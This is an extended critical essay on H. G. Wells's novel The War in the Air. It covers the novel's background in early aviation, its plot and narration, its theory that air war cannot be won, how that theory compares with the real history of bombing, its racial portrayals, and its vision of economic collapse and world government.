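# H. G. Wells's The War in the Air (1908) and the bombing of civilization

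## The novel, its story and flight in 1907

*The War in the Air* (1908) is a novel by H. G. Wells, the English author of *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*. It describes a world war, set about a decade after he wrote it, in which aircraft do most of the damage and industrial civilization collapses as a result. Wells argues throughout that nobody could win an air war between great powers or stop it once it had begun, and that the credit, trade and government of the modern world were too fragile to survive such a war. When he wrote the novel, few of his readers had seen an aeroplane leave the ground.

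### Flight in 1907

An airship is a powered, steerable craft that floats on gas, while an aeroplane is heavier than air and needs wings. In 1907 the public saw the airship as well ahead. Count Ferdinand von Zeppelin had flown his first rigid airship, with a metal framework inside the hull, over Lake Constance in July 1900. His LZ 3 flew in October 1906 and did well enough for the German parliament to vote him 500,000 marks. But the government would buy only an airship that could stay up for 24 hours, which the LZ 3 could not do, and in November 1907 Zeppelin's works began building a larger one. The British Army had flown its first airship, the *Nulli Secundus*, in September 1907.

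Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered, controlled flights in North Carolina on 17 December 1903 and went on practising over a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio. By the autumn of 1905 they had a machine that could fly many miles, but they then stayed on the ground for two and a half years. Their biographer Tom Crouch, in Smithsonian magazine's *1908*, explains that they feared imitators and would not show the aeroplane without a patent and a signed contract of sale. He writes that almost nobody realised, as 1908 opened, that winged flight was already more than four years old.

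Those who had heard of the Wrights often thought them frauds. General Aviation News (2011) quotes the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* from February 1906 as saying, "They are in fact either fliers or liars." But Scientific American's *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906) reported without ridicule the brothers' statement that they had made 160 flights averaging a mile each. Soldiers were interested too. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the Wrights signed a $200,000 contract with a French syndicate on 30 December 1905, on the condition that the aeroplane went to the French military. The demonstration flights required by the contract did not take place at the time.

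Wells built the Wrights' silence into his plot. In the first chapter, a soldier in a country inn describes "the remarkable case of the disappearing inventor", in which a man flies, the newspapers notice, and he vanishes. The Wrights, he says, "glided off stage" in 1904 or 1905. His listener suspects a secret society, but the soldier thinks war departments are more likely. The Wrights were in fact silent out of commercial caution, but they hoped to sell to armies, so the soldier's guess was reasonable in 1907. Wells develops it into the novel's premise that every great power is secretly building an air force while the public believes that flying has failed.

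### Writing and publication

Wells wrote the novel in about four months of 1907, while also working on *Tono-Bungay*, which he thought much the better book. The *Pall Mall Magazine* serialized *The War in the Air* from January to December 1908, with forty pictures by A. C. Michael, and George Bell & Sons published the book on 22 October 1908, before the serial ended. These dates come from *Wells 1908*, an entry on a website about Michael's work. Some accounts date the novel to January 1908, when the serial began. Hammond (1979), in *The War in the Air*, a chapter of his companion to Wells, writes that Wells regarded the novel as a "fantasia of possibility", one of several books in which he took some tendency in human affairs and imagined how it might develop.

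Aviation advanced quickly while the magazine was still printing the story. In January 1908 Henry Farman flew a one-kilometre circle in France and won a 50,000-franc prize. On 8 August Wilbur Wright flew in public for the first time, near Le Mans, and his flights over the following weeks silenced the sceptics. Samuel Cody made the first recognised powered flight in Britain on 16 October, six days before the book went on sale. By then readers could no longer dismiss the aeroplane as a rumour, as they still could when the first instalment appeared.

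The free Project Gutenberg edition, where many people now meet the novel, begins with a "Preface to Reprint Edition" that Wells did not write. It is signed "K.", who refers to Wells as "our author". K. also mentions ten years of experience since 1907 and says that Wells's book *War and the Future* appeared "this year", which points to 1917. K. recommends the novel as a "pamphlet story" in support of the League to Enforce Peace, an American campaign of the First World War for a league of nations, and states the moral bluntly: "It is chaos or the United States of the World for mankind." The preface is useful evidence of how a sympathetic reader took the book in wartime, but not of what Wells himself thought of it by then.

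### The story

Bert Smallways lives in Bun Hill, a Kentish village that London has absorbed, and helps to run a failing bicycle-hire shop. One summer a loud, vain stranger named Alfred Butteridge flies from the Crystal Palace to Glasgow and back in a small, easily controlled aeroplane, the Butteridge machine. While Butteridge argues with the British government over his terms, Bert and his partner give up the shop and try singing on beaches. At Dymchurch a balloon comes down with Butteridge and a fainting lady aboard. Bert is helping to hold the basket when it lurches, throwing out both passengers and tipping him in. The balloon carries him off alone with the plans of the machine.

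The wind takes him to Franconia, over a secret German airship park. The Germans shoot the balloon down, mistake him for Butteridge and carry him off with their fleet, which is just leaving under Prince Karl Albert to attack the United States. Bert watches it destroy an American fleet in the Atlantic and bomb New York. A gale drives the damaged flagship to Labrador, and another airship brings the survivors to the German base at Niagara. The Confederation of Eastern Asia, an alliance of China and Japan whose preparations the Germans had missed, attacks them there with a much stronger air force. Stranded on Goat Island, between the falls, Bert kills the prince, repairs a crashed Asian flying machine and escapes. He delivers Butteridge's plans to the American president, and copies go out across the United States and to Europe.

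By then the Panic, a worldwide collapse of credit, has led to famine, and a plague called the Purple Death follows. Bert gets home after a year of wandering, finds his sweetheart Edna and shoots the gang leader who is trying to force her into marriage. Bert and Edna live out their lives as peasants. In the epilogue, thirty years after the first German fleet set out, Bert's brother Tom takes a small nephew through the ruins of Bun Hill to look for a lost hen.

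### Two ways of telling it

Wells tells this story from two points of view. For most of the book he stays close to Bert, who is present at great events but understands very little of them. The narrator, however, is a future historian who comments on the war from what he calls "our present world state, orderly, scientific and secured". The shift between the two can be abrupt. The third chapter ends with the Germans shooting holes in Bert's balloon, and the fourth begins with several pages on patriotism, tariffs, alliances and the new German airship engine before returning to Bert, who "knew nothing" of any of it until he dropped into the middle.

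Bert sees the war only in fragments. Cycling through New York State, he passes ten men hanging from trees by the road and wonders why. A boy in a village further on tells him about the lynching of a Chinese man in the nearby woods, but nobody ever explains the ten. On the voyage home he sees an Asian ironclad and a British cruiser fight for three hours until dusk hides them, and near Oxford he watches part of an air battle and never learns who won. Most people caught up in a war would know about as much, and this limited view lets Wells show the collapse without giving his hero an improbable grasp of strategy.

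The historian's knowledge also has gaps. He works from "surviving fragments" of the period's writing and has to rely on Bert for the size of the German airship fleet, admitting that history does not record it, "but Bert counted nearly eighty". His tone also changes. In the opening chapters he chats like an Edwardian humorist, writes of "our time", and remarks that Bert could ride bicycles that would fall apart under "you or me". Later he writes as the citizen of a distant world state. Wells seems to have wanted both tones and not to have worried much about reconciling them.

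A reader weighing the novel as an argument can judge from the scenes in Bert's chapters whether people would behave that way. But nearly all the claims about causes come from the historian, and no one in the story is in a position to contradict him. His existence also means that civilization eventually recovers, though Wells doesn't explain how, and the people of Bun Hill see no sign of it after thirty years. In the epilogue, Tom explains that the war came first, then panic, famine and plague. When his nephew asks why people started the war, he answers that they couldn't stop themselves: "'Aving them airships made 'em." This is close to the account of the historian, who names Germany's new airship engine as the deciding cause, but Tom concludes that the war "didn't ought ever to 'ave begun."

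### Earlier wars in the air

Stories about future wars had been popular in Britain since George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), about an invasion of England. In *Competing Prophets*, a study of Wells and his rival George Griffith, Wood cites the literary historian I. F. Clarke's complaint that writers of these stories kept imagining brief battles and heroic individuals long after technology had made both obsolete. Other writers had put aircraft in the genre well before Wells did. The French illustrator Albert Robida drew them in *La Guerre au vingtième siècle* in the 1880s, and two English novels of 1893 described them attacking cities.

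Much earlier fiction gave the bombing of cities to outlaws and fanatics, whereas Wells gave it to regular states. In E. Douglas Fawcett's *Hartmann the Anarchist* (1893), a band of anarchists shells, bombs and burns much of London from an airship, as the first step in abolishing civilization. The historian Brett Holman, in Airminded's *The doom of the great city* (2007), points out that Fawcett was extrapolating from the anarchist terror of his day. Griffith's *The Outlaws of the Air* (1895) also ends with an attempt to destroy London from above, and Historic Croydon Airport describes a boys' story of 1902 in which two assassins try to bomb the royal family at Sandringham from a balloon. Wells knew this tradition. He reviewed *The Outlaws of the Air* for the *Saturday Review* in June 1895 and thought that Griffith, with more restraint, "might even rival Jules Verne at his best", as Wood records.

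The contrast does not hold as a general rule, though. Robida's aircraft serve nations at war. Reginald Wray's "A World at Stake", a 1903 magazine story that Historic Croydon Airport also mentions, has Germany attacking Britain. The most famous book of the group, Griffith's *The Angel of the Revolution* (1893), is the hardest to fit to the contrast. Its heroes are a secret brotherhood whom everyone calls the Terrorists, and they own the best airships in the world. But Griffith, fifteen years before Wells, also had governments bombing cities: Russia and France, fighting as ordinary allied powers, have a fleet of war-balloons that drop dynamite and wreck one fortress and city after another.

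It is doubtful whether Wells borrowed anything from Griffith. He has Bert read "that aeronautic classic, Mr. George Griffith's 'Clipper of the Clouds'", but that is the English title of a novel by Verne, so the line may be a slip or a joke at Griffith's expense. Griffith's admirers believe Wells did borrow from him. Wood finds the evidence thin and quotes a 1902 letter in which Wells grumbled to the novelist Arnold Bennett that American papers classed him with Griffith as "a purveyor of wild 'pseudo' scientific extravaganza".

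A narrower difference, over monopoly, does hold up. In both novels of 1893 one group has a decisive lead in the air and means to use it to settle the world's affairs. Griffith's brotherhood ends a world war in two days and then enforces disarmament on everyone. Fawcett's Hartmann expects anarchy to need a little supervision at first, which his airship and a later fleet will provide. Wells's Germans hope for a similar dominance. They believe that they alone are ready, and they plan to seize the air "as once the British seized the seas", but they are proved wrong within days because every other power has also been preparing in secret. Outlaws do get aircraft in Wells's novel, but only after the Butteridge plans become public. The machines then spread to "robber bands", "insurgent committees" and anyone else with a workshop, and by that stage hardly any states remain.

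## Why the arms race in the air leads to a war nobody can end

The Germans' mistake about their rivals comes at the end of a long arms race. Six great powers and a cluster of smaller states spend enormous sums on weapons, each hiding its own inventions while trying to discover everyone else's. Rumours spread that the British have an overwhelming gun one month, and that the Americans have a submarine that will drive every battleship off the seas the next. Each story sets off a war panic, but no war comes. The equipment changes completely every dozen years, while the people paying for it grow less warlike.

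Then Germany perfects the Pforzheim engine, which makes fast airships practical. The new airships can fly at ninety miles an hour, while none of France's can reach forty. The United States has a useful aeroplane descended from the Wrights' machine but, as far as the German planners know, no air force. Britain is still haggling with Butteridge. The Germans hear no news from Asia, which they explain by saying that "the yellow peoples were without invention". They conclude that it is "now or never" and plan to send one fleet across the Atlantic to beat the United States before it can arm, while a second hovers over the capitals of Europe until they give way.

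This is the reasoning of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects its advantage to shrink. The speed of airship manufacture makes the attack urgent. A battleship takes at least two years to build, so a country that falls behind at sea has time to notice and respond. An airship takes weeks, so Germany can turn a new engine into a fleet before anyone reacts, but any other industrial country could soon do the same. Fast production gives Germany a reason to start the war, but it also lets every country replace its losses and carry on. Wells does not spell out this second effect, though his plot depends on it.

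Secrecy also helps cause the war, because a fleet that nobody knows about can't deter an attack. Within hours of the German launch, a fleet of the Confederation of Eastern Asia is crossing the plain of the Ganges. The Confederation has had ten thousand men at work for every hundred in Germany, and it has several thousand airships against perhaps three hundred. The Germans would hardly have attacked if they had known this. The future historian remarks that people would have arranged "a Universal Peace Conference in 1900" if they had foreseen what air war would be like. He seems to think that understanding the danger in time would have been enough to prevent the war.

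### What causes the war

The historian gives three causes and does not rank them consistently. He first calls it the "essential fact" of the age's politics that science had brought people so close together that separate nations no longer made sense. Nations needed to merge, as the dukedoms of France had once merged, but instead they behaved "like ill-bred people in a crowded public car". He then dismisses the quarrels over tariffs and German ambitions in the Americas as "standing causes of offence" and names the engine as "the real deciding cause". A little later, he gives the sentence "He made the war" its own paragraph after describing how Prince Karl Albert won over a hesitating emperor.

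We can weigh these causes by removing each in turn. Without the prince, the emperor might have gone on hesitating, but the Confederation had already built its airships, presumably intending to use them. Without the engine, Germany would have had no reason to attack when it did, but the powers were working along such similar lines that another invention would probably soon have tempted one of them to attack. Without the rivalry between nations, neither the engine nor the prince would have led to a world war.

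The third cause matters most to Wells's argument, but he does the least to establish it. Readers can see the prince's vanity and the power of the airships, but for the claim that nations had become too small they have only the historian's word and a comparison with a crowded carriage. By the historian's own account, the rivalries between nations had gone on for years without a general war, so they cannot explain one without a weapon that rewarded whoever struck first.

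### Three peculiarities of air war

The historian finds three features of air fighting that stop anyone from winning the war once it has begun. First, an airship can destroy almost anything beneath it but cannot occupy or police what it has conquered, because its crew is only just large enough to fly and fight the ship. Second, early airships can do each other very little harm. A German airship as big as an ocean liner carries only one machine gun, and the crew's other options, ramming and boarding, are both close to suicidal. After their first battles, admirals on all sides prefer to avoid the enemy's fleet and bomb enemy cities.

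One reason nobody can end the war in Wells's novel is that both sides remain open to attack, whoever wins the battles. On land, a winning army shields the country behind it. At sea, a navy that has sunk the enemy's fleet can blockade its ports. In the air there is no front or harbour to watch, and "all directions lead everywhere". The winner would have to patrol all of the loser's territory, because a small airship can be deflated and hidden in a railway shed or a wood.

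Wells illustrates this with two imaginary powers, A and B. A has beaten B's fleet and hovers over B's capital with a thousand airships, threatening to bomb it unless B submits. B replies by wireless that three of its raiders are bombing A's chief manufacturing city. A denounces the raiders as pirates, bombs B's capital and goes off to hunt for B's remaining airships. B, "in a state of passionate emotion and heroic unconquerableness", starts building new ones in the ruins, so A has won nothing it can keep, despite outnumbering B by several hundred to one.

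The second peculiarity, the weakness of airships against each other, does not hold up well even within the novel. At Niagara the Asian airships, with better guns and hundreds of one-man flying machines, break a German fleet of sixty-seven airships in an afternoon. Wells's argument still works because this victory does not end the war, and the Americans fight the Asians as bitterly as they had fought the Germans. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third peculiarity. When Wells restated his thesis in the preface to the 1921 edition, he left out the second. He wrote that war in the air stops being an affair of "fronts" and becomes one of "areas", and that it grows less decisive as it grows more destructive, ending in "social destruction instead of victory".

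The example of A and B has its own weakness, because two governments that can't protect their cities have an excellent reason to make peace. Wells passes over this with a joke about B's heroic unconquerableness. He has to show why the governments would fail to agree, and his best attempt is the New York episode.

### The surrender and bombing of New York

The German fleet reaches New York late on a fine afternoon. The guns around the city open fire, but the airships climb to about twelve thousand feet and pass over unharmed. For a time the crowds on the roofs and the airship crews admire one another. When the wireless negotiations fail, five airships come down and attack the Navy Yard, City Hall, the business district and Brooklyn Bridge. New York surrenders before the night is over. It agrees to feed the fleet, replace its explosives, hand over the flotilla in the East River and pay forty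 million dollars.

The plan has worked perfectly so far, but the people of New York have not themselves surrendered, and many learn only from the newspapers that the city has. By morning the papers are calling the surrender a betrayal, and people are raising American flags on the roofs while the city's own police struggle to pull them down. Near Columbia University people fire on an airship from the windows of an apartment building. A party of young clubmen gets a gun working again and brings down the *Bingen* on Staten Island. When local householders start shooting at its crew, two other airships destroy every villa within a mile. Finally, in Union Square, a gun hidden behind office blinds blows up the *Wetterhorn*, and the prince orders his fleet to bomb the length of Broadway.

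The Germans need somebody with the authority to make New York keep its bargain, but they began by bombing City Hall. The trains have stopped, the telephones barely work, and the historian calls the city "a headless monster, no longer capable of collective submission". With no troops to land, the Germans can only drop more bombs, which weaken the authorities further. New York adds a point missing from the example of A and B, that governments under bombardment may want peace and be unable to deliver it.

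The argument is good, but two of the historian's remarks narrow it. He concedes that an undamaged government with a disciplined people would have kept the peace, so the result depends on the city as well as on the weapon. He also calls the massacre unavoidable partly because it was "impossible for the Prince to desist, and own himself defeated", though another commander might have accepted the insult and flown away. Prince Karl Albert does a good deal to keep the war going, even if he had rather little to do with causing it.

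### The knock-out blow

Between the world wars, most people in Britain who thought about bombing came to expect that it would end a war quickly, rather than make it endless as in Wells's novel. *The Next War in the Air* (Holman, 2014), a history of British fears of the bomber, describes the theory of the knock-out blow, in which an enemy would open the war with a sudden, intense bombardment of London and other cities and shatter the country in days or weeks, before it could mobilise. Holman's 2009 thesis, on which the book is based, dates the theory to writers of the First World War. The theory became a consensus in the 1920s and close to an orthodoxy in the 1930s, when pacifists and militarists shared it.

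Wells helped to supply the imagery. In *First and Last Things*, a non-fiction book he also published in 1908, he imagined wrecked food trains, vast unemployment and famine-driven rioting under skies dark with airships. In a later essay, *Quiet quitting H.G. Wells*, Holman judges this passage even closer to the knock-out blow than the novel is. Yet the passage also describes "the rear of the victor" as open to attack, which doesn't fit the theory because it leaves the victor no safer than the loser. Believers in the theory thought that one side would break first and the other would win, whereas in the novel every side breaks. Wood similarly contrasts Wells with Griffith, for whom control of the skies meant victory.

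Both views rest on the belief that a modern city cannot stand much bombing, which Wells still held after the First World War. Time magazine reported that he attacked Britain's Air League, which wanted a larger air fleet, and argued that a few bombers could destroy a city and that an air war between France and England would be virtual suicide. Wells and the later theorists disagree about whether bombing decides wars but agree that it destroys societies, and both questions can be checked against the historical record.

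### What bombing has done

*The War in the Air, by H. G. Wells*, a review on the blog From the Heart of Europe, points out that aeroplanes were first used in war in 1911, by Italy against Turkish forces in Libya. On 1 November of that year Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped four small bombs by hand near Tripoli. They did very little damage, and the war lasted almost another year.

German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. The worst raid, on London on 13 June 1917, killed 162. The raids frightened people and kept guns and fighters in Britain that the army wanted in France, but they did not bring Britain close to surrender. *A History of Bombing* in the London Review of Books states that bombing did not determine the outcome of the war. The weakness of airships against aircraft did not lead to stalemate either, because British pilots regularly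 shot them down with incendiary bullets from the autumn of 1916.

The Blitz was a much harder test. In 1937 British planners feared that bombing might kill 600,000 people in the first two months of a war. The German air force killed about 43,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941. That was dreadful but, as Holman says, far short of what people had feared during the Munich crisis of 1938. Food still reached the shops, and the government continued to function. Some of the fear had already faded before the Blitz. According to *The last knock-out blow*, on the Airminded website, novels about a knock-out blow from the air had stopped appearing shortly before the war, as experts began to think that air defence might work.

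In a new preface, Wells (1941) proposed his own epitaph: "I told you so. You damned fools." He was about half right. The Blitz did not decide the war, and neither did the much heavier bombing of Germany, which killed several hundred thousand civilians. The German state kept fighting until Allied armies had overrun the country. Wood, citing the historian Tami Davis Biddle, credits Wells with seeing this limit long before military planners did. But the social collapse he imagined did not happen in Britain, or even in Germany.

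The Second World War also ended in a complete victory, which Wells's third peculiarity should have ruled out. This was partly because nobody could build a useful bomber in a shed by the 1940s. Air forces needed large factories, airfields, fuel and trained crews, and the stronger side could bomb or capture all of these. The nearest thing to B's hidden raiders was the V-2 rocket, which German crews fired at London from woods and streets around The Hague. Allied aircraft never stopped the firing, which ended in March 1945 as advancing armies threatened to cut the crews off. Armies fight in the novel too, and a million Asian soldiers land on the Pacific coast, but Wells never lets them decide the war.

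Bombing has looked most decisive where only one side could do it. The London Review of Books recounts how British aircraft bombed the rebel leader Mohammed Abdille Hassan "into submission within a week" in Somaliland after the First World War, though ground troops also took part in that campaign. In Iraq the young Arthur Harris, later head of Britain's bombers, practised what the air force called "control without occupation" on villagers who had no aircraft to bomb London in return. Wells's Germans fail to achieve that kind of control over New York.

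Japan in 1945 is the hardest case. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people, and the emperor announced surrender on 15 August. Historians still dispute whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August mattered more. Those who credit the bombs point to the emperor's surrender broadcast, in which he spoke of a new and most cruel weapon. Their opponents reply that Japan's leaders had already endured the burning of more than sixty cities and had been hoping for Soviet help in negotiating a peace. Two days after the broadcast, the emperor explained the surrender to his armed forces by citing the Soviet attack, without mentioning the bombs.

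Even if the bombs did end the war, they are poor evidence for the knock-out blow as its believers described it. They came more than three and a half years after Pearl Harbor, against a blockaded country that had lost most of its navy. They do show that Wells's argument for an endless war holds only while the bombed country can still reach its attacker's cities, and Japan could no longer reach America's.

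### The Asian fleet and the "yellow peril"

Critics have also objected to Wells's portrayal of the Asian rival that the Germans overlook. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Yellow Peril*, Kaiser Wilhelm II seems to have coined that phrase in 1895 for the supposed threat from China and its neighbours. M. P. Shiel made the fear a type of fiction with *The Yellow Danger* (1898), in which Chinese hordes threaten to take over the world by weight of numbers. Wells's thousands of Asian airships seem to closely follow this type. In *The War in the Air, by H. G. Wells*, the From the Heart of Europe reviewer complains that Wells mocks the Western fear and then "ends up there himself", even including a jihad from the Gobi Desert to Morocco. The reviewer allows that this may pass as a corrective to the imperial complacency of the day. *Futures Past of Asiatic Racialization*, a scholarly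 chapter that discusses Wells alongside Shiel, argues that the storytelling of future-war fiction makes the peril seem real however an author portrays Asian people, which means that mocking the fear would be no defence.

The novel certainly mocks racial prejudice. The historian lists the "Yellow Danger" among the "thinly violent ideas" that fill Bert's head. The Germans' mistaken belief that Asians cannot invent helps lose them the war, and the historian praises the "great peoples" who took up European science and improved on it. He describes Americans hanging harmless Asians, and he writes that the dead of New York lay "as though they had been no more than Moors, or Zulus, or Chinese", a line aimed at readers who had never minded European bombardments elsewhere. Wells had shown this attitude before. Collins (2012), in *Foresight by H. G. Wells*, reproduces a passage from *When the Sleeper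 Wakes* in which the "Chinese spectre" has vanished and the average Chinese man has turned out to be "far more intelligent than the average European serf".

The plot also departs from the usual pattern. For some weeks the Confederation seems about to conquer the world, but then China revolts, barricades go up in Yokohama, and Asia falls apart under the same strains as the rest of the world. Wells uses insect imagery for Westerners as well as Asians, though it looks damning in a phrase like "Asiatic swarms". The German aircraft pour into the sky like "flies roused from filth", and the people of New York hum like angry bees.

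The criticism is stronger on which characters Wells portrays as individuals. The German Lieutenant Kurt befriends Bert, longs for a girl he met in the Alps and is sickened by what he has done to New York. No Asian character is developed this fully. A commander speaks two lines and an Indian engineer is named. Otherwise Asians appear in distant aircraft, as corpses, or as the swordsman who hacks a German engineer to death while Bert watches. Some of this follows from telling the story through Bert, but the historian isn't limited to Bert's view, and he too calls the Butteridge machine the weapon with which "the white men" could meet the Asian fliers.

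Wells's argument needed a power that the Germans had failed to notice, and racial contempt is a believable reason for that failure. But a few hundred well-designed airships from anywhere would have ruined the German plan as thoroughly as the novel's fleet of thousands. The fleet's overwhelming size probably owes more to the fiction of the 1890s than to his theory of war.

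## How the war brings down finance, government and daily life

The economy that both sides depend on has already failed by the time the Asian fleet attacks the Germans at Niagara. Wells describes the failure in Chapters VIII and XI, and most of it happens in banks, shops and factories that no bomb has hit.

### From panic to famine

The Panic begins when people realise what the war will cost and try to turn whatever they own into gold before prices fall any further. The historian remarks that the same thing had happened "in a mild degree" in earlier panics, but this time everyone does it at once. Within weeks people have hidden the gold in vaults, holes in the ground and the walls of houses, leaving only paper money that is losing its value. Banks stop paying. Factories run for another day or so, finishing orders for customers who are already bankrupt, and then close. Their workers have no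 wages to buy food with, and within three weeks of the start of the war there is famine in every working-class district in the world. Within a month emergency authorities have replaced ordinary law in every city and are keeping order with firearms and military executions.

Tom Smallways saw all this from his greengrocer's shop. He remembers the air raids mainly for their effect on trade: "it wasn't so much the people they killed as the business they stopped." He tells his nephew in the epilogue that cheques suddenly stopped being as good as money, leaving him with three of them. Five-pound notes went next, then silver. His last customer, a City man named Gluckstein, offered to pay by cheque the weight in gold of anything in the shop. While they argued about whether a cheque was still worth anything, unemployed men came in looking for food, heard about the offer and hanged Gluckstein from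 a lamp post as a "feenancier".

Wells is inconsistent about whether the Panic depends on bombing. In Chapter VIII credit collapses when the German airships are barely in sight of the Atlantic, so news of the war is enough to cause it. In Chapter XI the selling follows the loss of two navies and the burning of the world's four greatest cities. Either way, the unemployment and famine could follow without further damage, though Tom also remembers burning ships in the Thames and broken railway lines, which must have made the hunger worse. Bombing matters most after the Panic, because the raids continue, "destroying any hope of a rally". The historian says "the double effort destroyed" the emergency committees, which had to keep order on the ground while fighting a war in the air.

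Wells does not explain why industry stops for lack of money while every government is frantically building airships, which ought to provide a great deal of work. More than a year later, the War Office still has an aircraft works outside Birmingham, where it has gathered the region's best surviving craftsmen and enough provisions for a siege. A government that could do this after money had vanished could presumably have run some farms and railways in the same way. The collapse therefore results partly from the governments' choice to keep putting the fighting first.

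### The Butteridge machine and the Purple Death

Once the American president has Butteridge's plans for a flying machine, the authorities urge every town and parish to build it. This makes sense as a defence, because the machine is nearly as simple as a motor bicycle, easy to hide, and a match for the Asian fliers. But it is ideal for local raids and of little use for long expeditions, so many more groups can join the war and winning it becomes even harder. Robbers and rebels build the machine too, and the war between empires breaks up into countless small wars.

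Bert walks across England and sees parishes where people have fought over food and left the dead unburied. In others, a few justices, with a doctor or a farmer, have organised armed patrols, a food store and nursing for the sick. But raiders can land at any time to demand petrol or provisions, and even the best-run village lives in "almost intolerable watchfulness". The governments gave everyone the means of defence, and in doing so gave up whatever power they had to protect people.

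The machines probably could not have spread so far so late. Even something as simple as a motor bicycle has to be made in a factory and needs petrol. When Bert produces the plans in an American store, one of the men there calls it irony, because it is "too late to think of making 'em any more". Wells has the machines built anyway, although they do eventually run out. By the epilogue, nobody in Bun Hill has seen anything in the air for seven years.

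The Purple Death reaches England about a year into the war. It kills dogs, cats, rats and horses as well as people, and Tom has heard it blamed on eating rats, on starvation and on the Asians. The historian says only that it came "in the wake of the Famine". Hunger and bad drains spread disease, so an epidemic is believable, but the collapse Wells describes depends on an extraordinarily deadly one. The plague empties London and disperses the vigilance bands, and without it some of the organised parishes might have recovered. Governments survived the influenza of 1918–19, which killed tens of millions of people, many of them in countries exhausted by war.

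Within five years no organised government is left. The historian compares the change to the decline from the Roman Empire at its height to ninth-century Europe. Rome took centuries to fall, while modern civilization "was, as it were, blown up".

### Bun Hill after thirty years

About 150 people live in Bun Hill in the epilogue, growing vegetables and keeping cows and hens among the empty villas. An old Baptist minister leads them. When a house agent began asking about legal title to the houses, his neighbours ducked him in the pool by the gasworks for so long that he drowned. On Sundays the men wear looted frock coats and top hats, many of them without boots, and on weekdays everyone wears sacking and old carpet tied on with string. Many babies die within days of birth from illnesses that nobody understands.

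Wells makes these people worse off than real peasants because they are townspeople who have sunk to a peasant's life "without any of the simple arts a barbaric peasantry would possess". A medieval villager learned to spin, bake, brew and work metal from people who had always done so. The people of Bun Hill grew up with shops, piped water and drains, and had no older skills to return to when these were gone. They can't weave and can hardly sew. They cook badly over wood fires in drawing-room grates because the kitchen ranges burn too much fuel. They still plunder the ruins for clothes, but the supply shrinks every year. In Wells's view, a society that gives up its old crafts as it advances will fall below its starting point if the new system fails.

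He surely exaggerates. Plenty of Edwardian women could sew and bake, and thirty years is long enough to relearn breadmaking. Bert and Edna manage better on their patch of the Weald, where seven of their eleven children survive "the necessary hardships of their simple life". But his point is sound for skills that take years to learn and need tools made by someone else.

### The hallucination of security

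The historian is struck most by the "hallucination of security" in what people wrote before the war. He doesn't think they were stupid. For the first time in history, whole populations had more than enough to eat, most people in western Europe and America could read, and a man could travel round the world for less than a skilled worker earned in a year. After three hundred years of improvement, they naturally answered any doubter with "We'll worry through!"

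Wells argues that people had mistaken a run of good luck for a law. The forces holding society together had happened to outweigh those pulling it apart, but by a much smaller margin than anyone suspected, and nobody was maintaining the balance. Money depended on a traditional faith in gold. Some battleships cost as much as a whole year's spending on advanced education. Cheap newspapers inflamed national quarrels, and "no one troubled over the real dangers of mankind."

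Before Wells wrote the novel, Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway builder, had spent years studying what a great European war would do to the countries that fought it. In *The Future of War in its Technical Economic and Political Relations*, he argued that quick-firing rifles would pin armies behind earthworks until hunger or bankruptcy decided the war. He told the journalist W. T. Stead that the future of war was "not fighting, but famine". He calculated that feeding the soldiers of five great powers would cost £4 million a day, so that one year would cost more than all Europe's wars from Waterloo to 1878. Without imported wheat, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days in 1895. Bloch also recalled that the French minister Burdeau had asked a committee of economists how the population would eat during a war, but the army objected and the inquiry lapsed.

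Bloch and Wells both expected a war that nobody could win to end in social breakdown, but Bloch's version does not depend on aircraft. He expected shortages, rising prices and revolutionary politics to wear a country down gradually over a war of at least two years, whereas Wells's Panic takes days. Bloch also thought that Russia could bear the strain better than its neighbours, because it grew its own food and was less highly organised. This is close to Wells's belief that the most advanced societies have the most to lose.

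Norman Angell, an English journalist, made the best-known argument about war and credit in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He held that modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, which a conqueror destroys by trying to seize them. The Spectator's *Prophecies of Norman Angell* (1933) quotes his example of a German general looting the Bank of England. The looting would cause a run on every English bank, German banks with money in London would suffer too, and the general would find that his own balance in Berlin had "vanished into thin air". Jones's *The Economics of War and Conquest* (1915) summarises Angell's point that investors trusted the bonds of almost defenceless Holland more than those of Russia or Germany.

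Angell, like Wells, thought credit tied all the great powers together and that war would damage it everywhere. He hoped that once people understood this, they would stop seeing any profit in conquest. He did not say war was impossible, though many people later supposed he had. The Spectator points out that he went too far in 1910 when he denied that conquest could do lasting damage to another nation's trade. His argument can restrain only leaders who weigh the damage a war would do, and Wells's Prince Karl Albert is not one of them.

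### Whether anyone could have prevented it

Wells's historian gives two explanations for why mankind did not prevent the disaster. In Chapter VIII he blames ignorance, remarking that foresight would have brought a peace conference in 1900. In Chapter XI he blames a lack of will. He calls it "an idle question" whether mankind could have prevented the disaster, but still answers that "they could not, because they did not". He also says in one place that the war took the world by surprise and in another that its dangers were "manifest".

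The two can be partly reconciled. Anyone could see the growing armies and the national hatreds, while the peculiar effects of air war were harder to predict. But real events fit the second answer better, because some people had foreseen a great deal and governments had already held a peace conference. Pieczewski (2016), in *John Bloch's The Future of War*, describes how Tsar Nicholas II repeated Bloch's arguments when he called the Hague conference of 1899. Twenty-six countries attended, with Bloch as an observer. They founded a permanent court of arbitration and banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years, but on armaments they only recommended that governments consider limits. A second conference met in 1907, the year Wells wrote the novel, but the arms race went on.

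"They could not, because they did not" is a poor argument, since people often fail to do things they could have done. It makes more sense as a historian's impatience with a past he can't change. Wells's first readers were in a different position, because for them the war had not happened. The historian says that security had been "a thing still to be won—or lost", which implies that somebody could have won it.

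### The world state

Wells's remedy is the world state in which the historian lives. Under a single political order, there would be no rival nations racing each other in secret, and so no reason to build the airships. Wells says little else about this state, but the historian's complaints about the past suggest that it has planned cities, a different kind of money and a less wasteful education. The historian is also shocked that the old states had "practically no control over the press", which may make the world state less appealing to a modern reader.

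The larger gap is that the novel doesn't explain how the world state came about. Thirty years after the war began, England consists of villages, swineherds and ruins, and travellers report that fighting continues in the north and overseas. Wells shows no institution that might grow into a world government, and the historian says that it is "not within the design of this book" to tell the rest of the story. Wells described such a beginning in *The World Set Free* (1914), in which rulers hold a conference after an atomic war. K.'s preface to the 1917 reprint of *The War in the Air* presented chaos and world government as alternatives, but in the novel world government follows chaos, and Wells gives no reason why it should.

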